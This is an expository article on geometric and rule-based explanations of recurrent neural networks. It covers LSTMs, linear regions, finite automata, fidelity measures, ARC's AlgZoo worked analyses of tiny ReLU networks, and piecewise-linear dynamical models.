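# Geometric and rule-based explanations of recurrent neural networks and their faithfulness

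## Recurrent networks, linear regions and automata

A recurrent neural network processes sequential data, such as text, audio or sensor readings, one element at a time. After each element, it updates a vector called the hidden state and passes it to the next step, so early elements can affect the final output. Much of the world's speech recognition and machine translation used recurrent networks in the 2010s. Transformers have since replaced them for most language tasks, but recurrent networks are still used where data arrive in real time or computing power is limited.

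The numbers in a recurrent network's hidden state have no labels, and its output comes from a long chain of multiplications and nonlinear functions. This makes it hard to work out why a trained network gave a certain output, or what it will do on a whole class of inputs. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to replace the network with an explicit description, such as a map of regions with one simple formula in each, a machine with a few states, or a list of rules. Such a description is only as good as its match with the network, and researchers define that match in quite different ways.

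### The simple recurrent network and the LSTM

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write the update of the simple recurrent network, or Elman network, as

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step. Training sets the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ and the bias vector $b$, which are the same at every step. The S-shaped function tanh maps any number to a value between -1 and 1. The hidden state usually starts as all zeros, and a separate output function, often a plain classifier, turns the hidden state into an answer. A common variant replaces tanh with the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$.

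Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which adds a second memory vector, the cell state $c_t$. Six equations define it in its usual modern form:

$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)$$
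$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_{t-1} + b^c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the gates. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell state, keeping entries where it is near 1 and erasing them where it is near 0. The input gate $i_t$ scales the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, which holds the new content, before it is added to the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) stresses that only the forget gate's scaling and the addition of the scaled candidate change the cell state, and that a well-trained LSTM can hold information for several hundred steps.

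Consider an LSTM with a single unit, so that every vector is one number. Its forget gate is $\sigma(3)$ and its output gate is $\sigma(1)$ at every step. Its input gate is $\sigma(4x_t - 2)$, and its candidate is $\tanh(2x_t + h_{t-1})$. The cell state and hidden state both start at 0, and the input is 1 twice in a row.

| Step | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state | Output gate | Hidden state |
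|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.964 | 0.953 × 0 + 0.881 × 0.964 = 0.85 | 0.731 | 0.731 × tanh(0.85) = 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.987 | 0.953 × 0.85 + 0.881 × 0.987 = 1.68 | 0.731 | 0.731 × tanh(1.68) = 0.682 |

If the third input were 0, the input gate would drop to 0.119 and the cell would retain its memory almost unchanged, with its state falling only from 1.68 to 1.67.

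An LSTM's hidden state always stays between -1 and 1, because it is a gate value below 1 multiplied by a tanh. The cell state has no such limit. Each step keeps at most all of its old value and adds a product smaller than 1 in magnitude, so it can grow by up to 1 per step. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, therefore restrict the initial hidden state to between -1 and 1 but allow the initial cell state to be any real number.

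Glunt, Siefert and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks*, place both vectors between -1 and 1. This is wrong for the cell state, which leaves that range on the second step of the toy unit above. Their demonstration starts from the cell state their network had reached after 800 steps, so the error may not have affected it. But a set that covered only cell states between -1 and 1 would miss states that LSTMs reach.

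A particular network can still have a limit on its cell state. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves in its appendix that, with finite weights and bounded inputs, every forget gate stays below some number $\varphi$ less than 1, which keeps the cell state within $1/(1-\varphi)$. This limit is about 21 for the toy unit and 1,000 for a unit whose forget gate can reach 0.999. The proof requires gates that never reach 1, but the piecewise-linear "hard sigmoid" gates in the network of Glunt and colleagues do reach it.

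The original LSTM had no forget gate. It carried over the old cell state with a fixed weight of 1, so the state could keep growing on input with no natural breaks. According to the tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019), this was the reason for adding a gate that could learn to reset the state.

The output gate makes an LSTM harder to explain. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a cell can gather information over many steps without affecting the rest of the network while its output gate is near 0, then suddenly affect it when the gate opens. An explanation based only on the hidden state would not show this information until the gate opened.

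### Unrolling

Fix the length of the sequence and the loop disappears. Write $R$ for the one-step update. For three inputs,

$$h_3 = R(x_3, R(x_2, R(x_1, h_0)))$$

Unrolling a recurrent network over three updates gives a feedforward network, in which numbers pass through a stack of layers and never return to an earlier one. The three layers have the same weights, and each receives a new input. Unrolling lets researchers apply tools built for feedforward networks. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) list unrolling among the main ways to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a recurrent network's answer, and note that it takes more computation. An input with 200 steps requires 200 layers, and a result for length 200 may not hold at length 201.

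### Linear regions and polytopes

An affine function, such as $3x - 2y + 1$, multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results and a constant, so its graph is flat. A ReLU unit either passes its input through (on) or outputs 0 (off), and both are affine. The whole network is therefore affine when the on or off state of every unit is fixed. The list of these states is the activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region.

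A recurrent network small enough to work out by hand can track the parity of a string of bits, that is, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Let $p$ be the parity so far, 0 for even and 1 for odd, let $x$ be the next bit, and let $s = p + x$. Two ReLU units give the new parity:

$$p' = \max(0, s) - 2\max(0, s - 1)$$

When $s$ is 0 or less, both units are off and the result is 0. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the result is $p + x$. When $s$ is above 1, both are on and the result is $2 - p - x$. This gives three regions, each with its own affine formula. The fourth pattern, with the first unit off and the second on, never occurs because $s$ can't be both 0 or less and above 1. One step of this network computes XOR, the parity of two bits. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) also uses XOR as its worked example, and its network also divides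 the plane into three regions.

Each entry in an activation pattern amounts to a linear inequality that specifies whether a unit's input is above 0. A region is the set of points that satisfy all the inequalities, so it has flat sides and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A bounded region is a polytope. When $p$ and $x$ are restricted to values between 0 and 1, the parity network splits the resulting square into two triangles, apart from the corner where both are 0. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) argues for using such regions as explanations because, within each one, the whole network reduces to a single linear transformation for each output.

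Authors count regions in different ways. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) separates activation regions, one per pattern, from linear regions in a looser sense, since two neighbouring patterns can have the same formula, for instance when a unit switches on but its outgoing weight is 0. Counting by pattern gives the higher number and keeps every region convex.

The problem is the number of regions. Suppose we unroll the parity network over $T$ steps and each input can be any number between 0 and 1. From the second step on, $s$ can be above or below 1 regardless of the earlier steps, so the space of input sequences splits into $2^{T-1}$ regions, each with a different formula. With only two ReLU units, the network has 512 regions at ten steps and more than half a million at twenty.

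Dividing the state space into linear regions keeps the number of regions from growing with sequence length. *Transformation of ReLU-based recurrent neural networks from discrete-time to continuous-time* (2020) treats a network whose ReLUs act directly on its $M$ state variables. The signs of those variables divide the state space into $2^M$ regions, each with one linear map, so the number of regions grows exponentially with $M$.

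An ordinary LSTM has no linear regions in this sense, because sigmoid and tanh are not linear on any interval. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the piecewise-linear description to recurrent networks and then to multiplicative interactions like those in an LSTM, but the product of two quantities that vary with the input is generally not affine, even when both quantities are. Lin and colleagues identify these products as the hard part of verifying an LSTM.

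### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of them the start, and a fixed table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol. Some states count as accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it ends in one of them. Two states suffice for parity:

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd |
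| Odd (accepting) | Odd | Even |

On the string 1011, the automaton passes through odd, odd, even and odd, and accepts. The same table works for strings of every length. The parity network from the last section has half a million regions at twenty steps, but it behaves exactly like this automaton whenever its inputs are 0s and 1s. Which description is simpler therefore depends a good deal on which inputs matter.

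Some recurrent networks can recognize languages that no finite automaton can, such as the strings of $n$ a's followed by exactly $n$ b's. Checking these strings requires keeping count of the a's, and a machine with a fixed number of states cannot do so once $n$ is large enough. An LSTM can keep the count in its cell state. When the forget and input gates are close to 1 and the candidate is near 1 or -1, an entry of the cell state rises or falls by about 1 per symbol. The hidden state of a tanh network cannot do this indefinitely, because its entries stay between -1 and 1.

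Weiss and colleagues trained a ten-unit LSTM on such strings with $n$ up to 100, and it classified them well up to $n = 256$. Because its gates stayed slightly below 1, small errors accumulated until it began to accept strings with one b too many. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*. They found that the counters LSTMs learn are prone to collapse, and that a test can miss the collapse if the strings to be rejected are very different from those to be accepted. In either case, an automaton can match a counting LSTM only up to some length.

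There is a pedantic reply. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a tanh network has finitely many possible hidden states and is, strictly, a finite automaton already. With ten units in 32-bit arithmetic its table could have up to $2^{320}$ states, and nobody would learn anything from reading it. (What a description needs besides a match before it explains anything is a question for later.)

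### Equal, containing, or mostly agreeing

A description can equal the network on every input, meaning that no input exists on which the network and the automaton give different labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use this condition in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. Any such claim must state which set of inputs it covers. For example, the parity automaton equals the parity network on bit strings of every length, but it has no transition for an input of 0.5.

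A description may instead be a set guaranteed to contain every input of interest paired with the network's output for it. Glunt and colleagues call such a set an over-approximation, and it may contain other pairs too. As $s$ runs from 0 to 2, the graph of the parity network's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A rectangle 2 wide and 1 high contains this graph. The triangle between the graph and the horizontal axis also contains it, and is tighter because it has half the area.

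Any property that holds at every point of the triangle also holds for the network, for example that the output never exceeds 1. The converse can fail, because the triangle also contains points the network never produces, such as $s = 1$ with output 0. A proof may therefore fail because of such a point even when the network has the property. People accept these extra points because exact methods, as Lin and colleagues note, require a lot of computation and scale badly.

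The weakest relation is agreement on most inputs. It is measured by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the description and the network give the same output, right or wrong. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of test inputs on which an output is correct for the task. Suppose we compare a faulty network meant to report parity with the parity automaton and with the cruder rule "odd if the string contains exactly one 1, otherwise even" on four strings.

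| String | Correct answer | Network | Parity automaton | "Exactly one 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | odd | odd | odd |
| 11 | even | even | even | even |
| 101 | even | even | even | even |
| 0111 | odd | even | odd | even |
| Accuracy | | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Fidelity to the network | | | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The cruder rule describes this network better than the automaton does, at least on these four strings, even though the automaton describes parity better. Fidelity measures only whether outputs match, not whether the network works anything like the rule, which is the question of faithfulness.

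A description's accuracy and its fidelity can differ by at most the network's error rate, because when the network is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. If the network is perfect, the two figures are equal, and a high score cannot show whether the description has captured the network or just the task. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem and flipped the labels of four training strings to get a more realistic test. In a single trial on one simple bit-string grammar, a recurrent network with multiplicative connections still classified 99 percent of the test strings correctly, but the automaton they extracted from it agreed with it on 40 percent.

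## Exact linear regions of small ReLU recurrent networks

When a ReLU recurrent network reads sequences of a fixed length, its linear regions and the affine formula in each give its exact output for every sequence. For the smallest networks, a person can write down every region and deduce the network's accuracy from them.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

Consider a ReLU network with $d$ units that reads one number per step and has no bias terms:

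$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_t + w x_t), \qquad \text{output} = V h_n$$

Put the on and off states after $t$ steps into a diagonal matrix $D_t$, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by $D_t$ has the same effect as applying ReLU, provided the pattern is the right one for that input. For three inputs, substituting each step into the next gives

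$$V h_3 = V D_3 W D_2 W D_1 w\, x_0 + V D_3 W D_2 w\, x_1 + V D_3 w\, x_2$$

Every input now has a fixed coefficient, and earlier inputs pass through more of the masked matrices. *Mad Max* (2018) gives the same kind of formula for multilayer recurrent networks, as a sum over all paths that run forward in time and upward through the layers.

The same substitution gives the region of inputs that share an activation pattern. Within this region, each unit's value before ReLU, an entry of $W h_t + w x_t$, is a linear function of the inputs so far. The pattern fixes the sign of each value, which gives one linear inequality per unit per step, or $dn$ inequalities for $d$ units and $n$ steps. Without biases, every boundary passes through the origin, so the regions are unbounded cones. They become polytopes only when the inputs have a bounded range.

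### A two-neuron network built by hand

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models. One family of networks in the collection finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each network gives every position a score, called a logit, and its answer is the position with the highest score. The smallest network in this family has two hidden units and 10 weights. It takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

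ARC also gives a set of weights, all plus or minus 1, that solves this task perfectly:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} +1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & +1 \\ +1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} +1 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the first number, the two units hold $\max(0, x_0)$ and $\max(0, -x_0)$. One of these is always 0, and the first minus the second is $x_0$. Multiplying by $W$ therefore gives $-x_0$ and $x_0$, whatever the sign of $x_0$. The second number adds $x_1$ to the first unit and subtracts it from the second, so after ReLU the units hold

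$$\max(0, x_1 - x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0, x_0 - x_1)$$

The first logit is the first unit minus the second, which is $x_1 - x_0$. The second logit is the opposite, $x_0 - x_1$. The second logit minus the first is the quantity that decides the answer:

$$\Delta = (x_0 - x_1) - (x_1 - x_0) = 2(x_0 - x_1)$$

When $x_0$ is larger, $\Delta$ is positive and the network correctly picks the second position.

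Two units over two steps could have 16 activation patterns. Apart from ties and zeros, only four occur, one for each combination of the sign of $x_0$ and the order of the two numbers. All four give the same formula for $\Delta$, so the network has four linear regions if regions are defined by activation pattern, but only one if they are defined by formula.

### The six regions of the trained network

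The trained version is not as neat. ARC first rescales it. Because ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $k$, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $k$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $k$ changes nothing in the output. (A unit's weight to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it stays put.) This brings the input weights to exactly $+1$ and $-1$. The recurrent weights then have the form

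$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -p & q \\ r & -s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 < p, s \le 1, \qquad q, r \ge 1$$

The output weights have the same signs as in the hand-built network, so $\Delta$ equals $v$ times the second unit minus $u$ times the first, for some positive $u$ and $v$. These facts are enough to work out every region. If $x_0$ is positive, the units hold $x_0$ and 0 after the first step. Before the second ReLU, their values are $x_1 - p x_0$ and $r x_0 - x_1$, and the signs of these split the half-plane $x_0 > 0$ into three pieces. The half-plane $x_0 < 0$ is also split into three pieces.

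| Region | Units on at step 2 | $\Delta$ | Coefficient of $x_0$ compared with that of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0 > 0$, $x_1 > r x_0$ | first | $u(p x_0 - x_1)$ | smaller |
| $x_0 > 0$, $x_1$ between $p x_0$ and $r x_0$ | both | $(up + vr)x_0 - (u + v)x_1$ | nearly equal |
| $x_0 > 0$, $x_1 < p x_0$ | second | $v(r x_0 - x_1)$ | larger |
| $x_0 < 0$, $x_1 > s x_0$ | first | $u(q x_0 - x_1)$ | larger |
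| $x_0 < 0$, $x_1$ between $q x_0$ and $s x_0$ | both | $(uq + vs)x_0 - (u + v)x_1$ | nearly equal |
| $x_0 < 0$, $x_1 < q x_0$ | second | $v(s x_0 - x_1)$ | smaller |

The network's answer is always correct in the four regions where only one unit is on. In the first row, for example, $x_1$ exceeds $r x_0$ and hence $p x_0$, so $\Delta$ is correctly negative. All errors must occur in the two regions where both units are on, since these contain the line $x_0 = x_1$ on which the correct answer changes.

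There the network is exactly right only if the two coefficients are equal. For positive $x_0$ this requires $v(r - 1) = u(1 - p)$, and for negative $x_0$ it requires $u(q - 1) = v(1 - s)$. The hand-built weights satisfy both conditions by making $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ all equal to 1, which also shrinks the two regions to nothing. In the trained network, the deviations from 1 only need to cancel, and they do so to within about 1 part in 2,048.

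The error rate follows from a little geometry. In each of the two regions, the network changes its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near slope 1, that is a change in angle of half as much, so the thin wedge of wrong answers is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. The two wedges together span 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC tests the network on standard Gaussian inputs, which are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the share of errors is this angle divided by a full turn:

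$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. It is a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, deduced from the weights. Computing the coefficients more precisely would make the estimate exact up to rounding.

### Why listing regions stops working

A network with $d$ units over $n$ steps has $dn on-or-off states, which gives up to $2^{dn}$ activation patterns, but many of these are impossible. The first step depends only on the sign and size of $x_0$, and only the sign affects which units are on. At most two first-step patterns therefore have regions with nonzero volume, however many units there are. With the sign fixed, rescaling can set $x_0$ to 1 or $-1$, which leaves $t - 1$ free inputs at step $t$. The $d$ new boundaries can cut that space into at most $\binom{d}{0} + \binom{d}{1} + \dots + \binom{d}{t-1}$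 pieces. Multiplying these limits over the steps gives a much smaller upper bound than $2^{dn}$.

| Units, steps | Weights | Conceivable patterns | Ceiling after removing impossible ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 4, 3 | 32 | 4,096 | 110 |
| 16, 10 | 432 | about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ | about $4 \times 10^{31}$ |

The trained two-unit network reaches its ceiling of six. A computer could easily check 110 regions, but nothing could check $10^{31}$.

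The largest network could have far fewer regions than its upper bound. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes networks built to have as many regions as possible, such as one with a single input, four units per layer and $4^L$ regions over $L$ layers. Ordinary weights rarely produce so many. For random networks with one input and one output, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the average number of regions in an interval grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. That result does not cover a recurrent network that reads ten numbers, because the unrolled network has ten inputs and reuses the same weights at every layer. Its ten-dimensional input space can also hold many more regions than any single line crosses. ARC expects the number of regions in its models to grow exponentially with depth.

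Even a complete list of regions might not count as understanding the network. ARC accepts the region-by-region check for the 10-weight network but would reject it for a much deeper one, because the checks would then contain more information than the weights they are meant to explain. *REALM* (2026) raises a more practical problem with feedforward networks, where many exact regions are tiny or contain a single data point. It instead uses the activation patterns to find a few broader regimes and fits a simple model in each, so the result no longer matches the network exactly.

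### Symmetries in the 32-weight network

ARC's next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC still worked through regions, but used approximate symmetries to avoid treating each region separately. The hand-built two-unit network has an exact symmetry. If both inputs change sign, its two units swap values and $\Delta$ changes sign, so a proof for positive $x_0$ also covers negative $x_0$. A trained network has such symmetries only approximately, so using each one saves work but adds some error.

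ARC produced two estimates of this network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a set of hand-built weights that is right 99.99 percent of the time, so neither the task nor having only four units makes the trained network's errors unavoidable.

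### Running maxima in the 432-weight network

The largest of the three networks has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. For this network, ARC abandoned the analysis of linear regions and looked for quantities stored by the hidden units, often called features.

Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

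$$a_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_t + b_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - a_t - b_t)$$

where $a$ is unit 2 and $b$ is unit 4. Let $M_t$ be the largest of 0 and the first $t$ inputs, with $M_0 = 0$. ARC's claim is that unit 2 holds the running maximum from one step earlier, $M_{t-1}$, and unit 4 holds the latest increase, $M_t - M_{t-1}$.

The proof is by induction. After the first input, unit 2 holds 0 and unit 4 holds $\max(0, x_0)$, as claimed. Suppose the claim is true after $t$ steps. The two units then add up to $M_t$, which is never negative, so unit 2 becomes $M_t$. Unit 4 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - M_t)$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - z) = \max(y, z) - z$, this equals $\max(x_t, M_t) - M_t$, which is $M_{t+1} - M_t$. The claim is therefore true after $t + 1$ steps.

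Units 6 and 7 build on this pair. Unit 7 subtracts the new input from the sum of units 2 and 4, and unit 6 subtracts it from unit 2 alone. Because unit 2 lags by one step, unit 6 ends up with the maximum of all the inputs except the second most recent, minus the newest input. Here are the four units on a short sequence, with the idealized weights:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
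| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the third row, adding the input of −0.3 back to unit 7 gives 1.2, the maximum so far. Adding it back to unit 6 gives 0.5, the maximum excluding 1.2.

Unit 1 adds units 2, 4 and 6 and subtracts unit 7 and the new input, which gives the maximum with the third most recent input left out. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is omitted, and it then drops to the second-largest. But all of them include 0, so they cannot be used to find the second-largest number when fewer than two of the ten inputs are positive, which happens in 11 of every 1,024 Gaussian sequences on average.

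ARC extended the pattern by hand to a network with 22 units that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 percent of the time. The trained network has only 16 units, so it can't be a copy of this design. Three things remained unexplained:

- Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and the argument for the first five relied on most of their weights being near 0.
- ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one.
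- The formulas are approximate, and ARC did not track the errors, which matter more for the more complicated units.

So the features did not lead to an estimate of the 95.3 percent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes a similar kind of estimate for wide feedforward networks with random weights, but the network here is narrow and trained.

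Readers worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One fitted a formula to units 1, 6, 7 and 8, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in what the recurrent weights pass to these units, though only about 95 percent for some subsets.

Another reader found that setting every input except the two largest to 0 raised the network's accuracy to 100 percent, and described the hidden state as moving along a spiral whose angle encodes the position. Someone replied by asking the reader to use this account to estimate the accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of just observing them. The reader then went back to activation patterns and found that the pattern of active units after a large input was quite stable, so the masked matrices could be multiplied into a single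 linear map for each pair of positions. There are only 90 ordered pairs of positions, compared with $10^{31}$ regions. But the network makes no errors on the simplified sequences, so analyzing it on them can't explain why it fails on 4.7 percent of the full ones.

### Rules from the regions of feedforward networks

A region's inequalities and formula already form a rule: if the inequalities hold, the output is the formula's weighted sum. Researchers have mostly developed this idea for feedforward networks. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presented an early version called OpenBox. It uses the weights of the region's formula to explain why an input got its label, and the weights of the region's boundaries to explain why the input belongs to that region.

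OpenBox lists only the regions that contain training data, so it may miss others between the data points. For a network with 22 hidden units trained on 20,000 points in a plane, it found 266 patterns out of about 4.2 million conceivable ones. The rules were exact but not always readable. On pictures of coats and pullovers, the weights looked cluttered until Chu and colleagues retrained the network with sparse, non-negative weights, which barely changed its accuracy.

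In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Hector Woods, Philippa Ryan and Rob Alexander use regions to answer "why" and "why not" questions. To explain why an input got its label, their method collects the inequalities that define the input's region and adds the condition that this label scores higher than all the others. It then tests each inequality with a linear program, which finds the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints, and deletes those that the rest imply.

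For the hand-built two-unit network with inputs 2 and 1, the deletions leave $x_0 > 0$ and $x_0 > x_1$ as the explanation for choosing the second position. Only the second condition matters to the decision, because the network gives the same answer for inputs −1 and −2. The method keeps the first because the two cases have different activation patterns, even though their formulas are the same. Its explanations are therefore minimal for one region, but not necessarily for the decision.

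To answer "why not", the method first checks whether the other label occurs anywhere in the same region. If it doesn't, the method flips one unit in the pattern at a time, then two, and so on, until it reaches a region where the other label occurs. The inequalities that changed are the explanation. In the same example, no single flip works, but flipping both units at the second step replaces $x_0 > x_1$ with $x_1 > x_0$, which is the desired explanation. With $n$ units, "why" takes about $n$ linear programs, while "why not" could require searching all $2^n$ patterns. The fewest flips also may not correspond to the smallest change in the input.

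The paper has no experiments, and it calls its own explanations "arguably not very satisfying" because of the number and complexity of the inequalities. As a shorter alternative, it suggests reporting the range of each input within the region. This can lose the reason for the network's answer. For example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, each input ranges from 0 to 1 in the triangle $x_0 > x_1$ and also in the triangle with the opposite answer.

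Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute the formula for one input at a time by multiplying masked weight matrices. They tested this on several datasets and found that regions soon become very specific. With 28 hidden units in three layers, the training portion of a set of 4,601 emails fell into 1,981 regions, or fewer than two emails per region on average. The test emails fell into 507 regions, and 235 of these contained no training email. Each formula was exact, but a catalogue made from the training data would have lacked the formulas for those 235 regions.

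An exact formula also lets a user calculate the effect of changing an input, as long as the change stays within the region. Barua and colleagues estimate how far the input can move within the region by dividing each unit's value before ReLU by the length of its weight vector and taking the smallest result. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the quotient is the distance the input can move before the unit switches, but for deeper units it is a distance in the previous layer's outputs. Their estimates are therefore unreliable for networks with more than one hidden layer. Dividing by the length of each unit's combined weights on the original inputs would correct this.

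### What carries over to unrolled recurrent networks

All of this algebra applies to an unrolled ReLU recurrent network, with the whole sequence as one input, but the size of the unrolled network is an obstacle. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) says that $t$ steps require $t - 1$ extra copies of the memory units, which is 144 more units for ARC's 16-unit network over ten steps. It also says that the difficulty of checking a property grows exponentially with the size of the network.

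For a single sequence, a "why" explanation would still take little computation. The 432-weight network would need about 170 small linear programs, one for each unit at each step and one for each competing position. A "why not" search might have to check all $2^{160}$ patterns in the worst case. The resulting rule would also have separate, unrelated conditions for unit 4 at step 3 and unit 4 at step 7, and it would have to be recomputed for a sequence of 11 numbers. Unlike a list of regions, the running-maximum formula describes the loop and so covers every step at once, though it only approximates the trained network.

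Researchers can also keep some units exact and approximate the rest. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does this for ReLU recurrent networks that control a system and receive its state back as input. If a unit's value before ReLU can lie anywhere between $-l$ and $m$, where $l$ and $m$ are positive, the graph of ReLU over that range has a bend at 0 and fits inside a triangle of area $lm/2$. The method ranks the units by this area, keeps the bend for those with the largest triangles and replaces the others with their triangles. If it keeps enough units exact, the computed set of reachable states is exact. Otherwise the set is an over-approximation, which can still be enough to prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state.

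## Recurrent networks trained to have few linear regions

Researchers who model physical and biological systems have built networks that can have only a few linear regions, then studied how the hidden state moves between them. This work grew out of fixed-point analysis, an older method for smooth networks. ARC, by contrast, trained its networks only to give the right answer and did not limit the number of regions.

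### Fixed points of smooth networks

A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged. David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed in 2013 how to find such states in a trained network and use them to work out what it does. Hold the input constant and write the update as $F$. A fixed point $h^*$ satisfies $F(h^*) = h^*$, and for a small displacement $\delta$,

$$F(h^* + \delta) \approx h^* + J\delta$$

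where the matrix $J$ holds the partial derivatives of $F$ at $h^*$. If all the eigenvalues of $J$ are smaller than 1 in magnitude, small displacements die out and the fixed point is stable. An eigenvalue larger than 1 means that displacements grow in some direction. A saddle has eigenvalues of both kinds, so it attracts from some directions and repels in others.

A network with one tanh unit and the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. The fixed point at 0 is unstable because the slope of the update there is 2, and the other two are stable because the slope there is 0.17. The network is a one-bit memory because any positive starting value ends up near 0.96 and any negative one near −0.96.

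The linear approximation is accurate only near the fixed point. Around 0 it doubles the state at every step, so a state that starts at 0.1 should reach 1.6 after four steps. The network reaches only 0.85, because tanh cannot exceed 1. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* explains that this makes it hard to choose which fixed point to expand around, and that errors build up when the linear pieces are used to reconstruct a whole trajectory. To address these problems, the paper trains a switching linear model alongside the network.

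### Almost-linear networks

A ReLU network has no such approximation error within a region, but it has $2^M$ regions when each of its $M$ state variables has a ReLU. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, put ReLUs on only $P$ of the $M$ units and left the others linear:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W \phi_P(h_{t-1}) + b$$

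The matrix $A$ is diagonal, $W$ is a full matrix, and $\phi_P$ applies ReLU to the last $P$ entries of the hidden state. A network with inputs has an extra term, $C x_t$. Each ReLU unit adds one flat boundary, where its entry is 0, so there are at most $2^P$ regions. With 20 units, the limit is four regions for $P = 2$ and more than a million for $P = 20$.

Each region's symbol $\sigma$ is its activation pattern, written as a string of $P$ bits. Within the region the update is

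$$h_t = F_\sigma h_{t-1} + b, \qquad F_\sigma = A + W D_\sigma$$

where $D_\sigma$ is the diagonal on-off matrix for that pattern, with linear units always counted as on. Setting $h_t$ equal to $h_{t-1}$ and solving gives the region's fixed point:

$$h^*_\sigma = (I - F_\sigma)^{-1} b$$

This fixed point may lie outside the region, where the formula no longer applies. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), which extends these models to continuous time, calls such a point virtual and a point inside its region real. It notes that most fixed points are virtual in practice, and that checking every region takes a lot of computation when $P$ is large. Virtual points still matter because the state moves as if they were real until it leaves the region.

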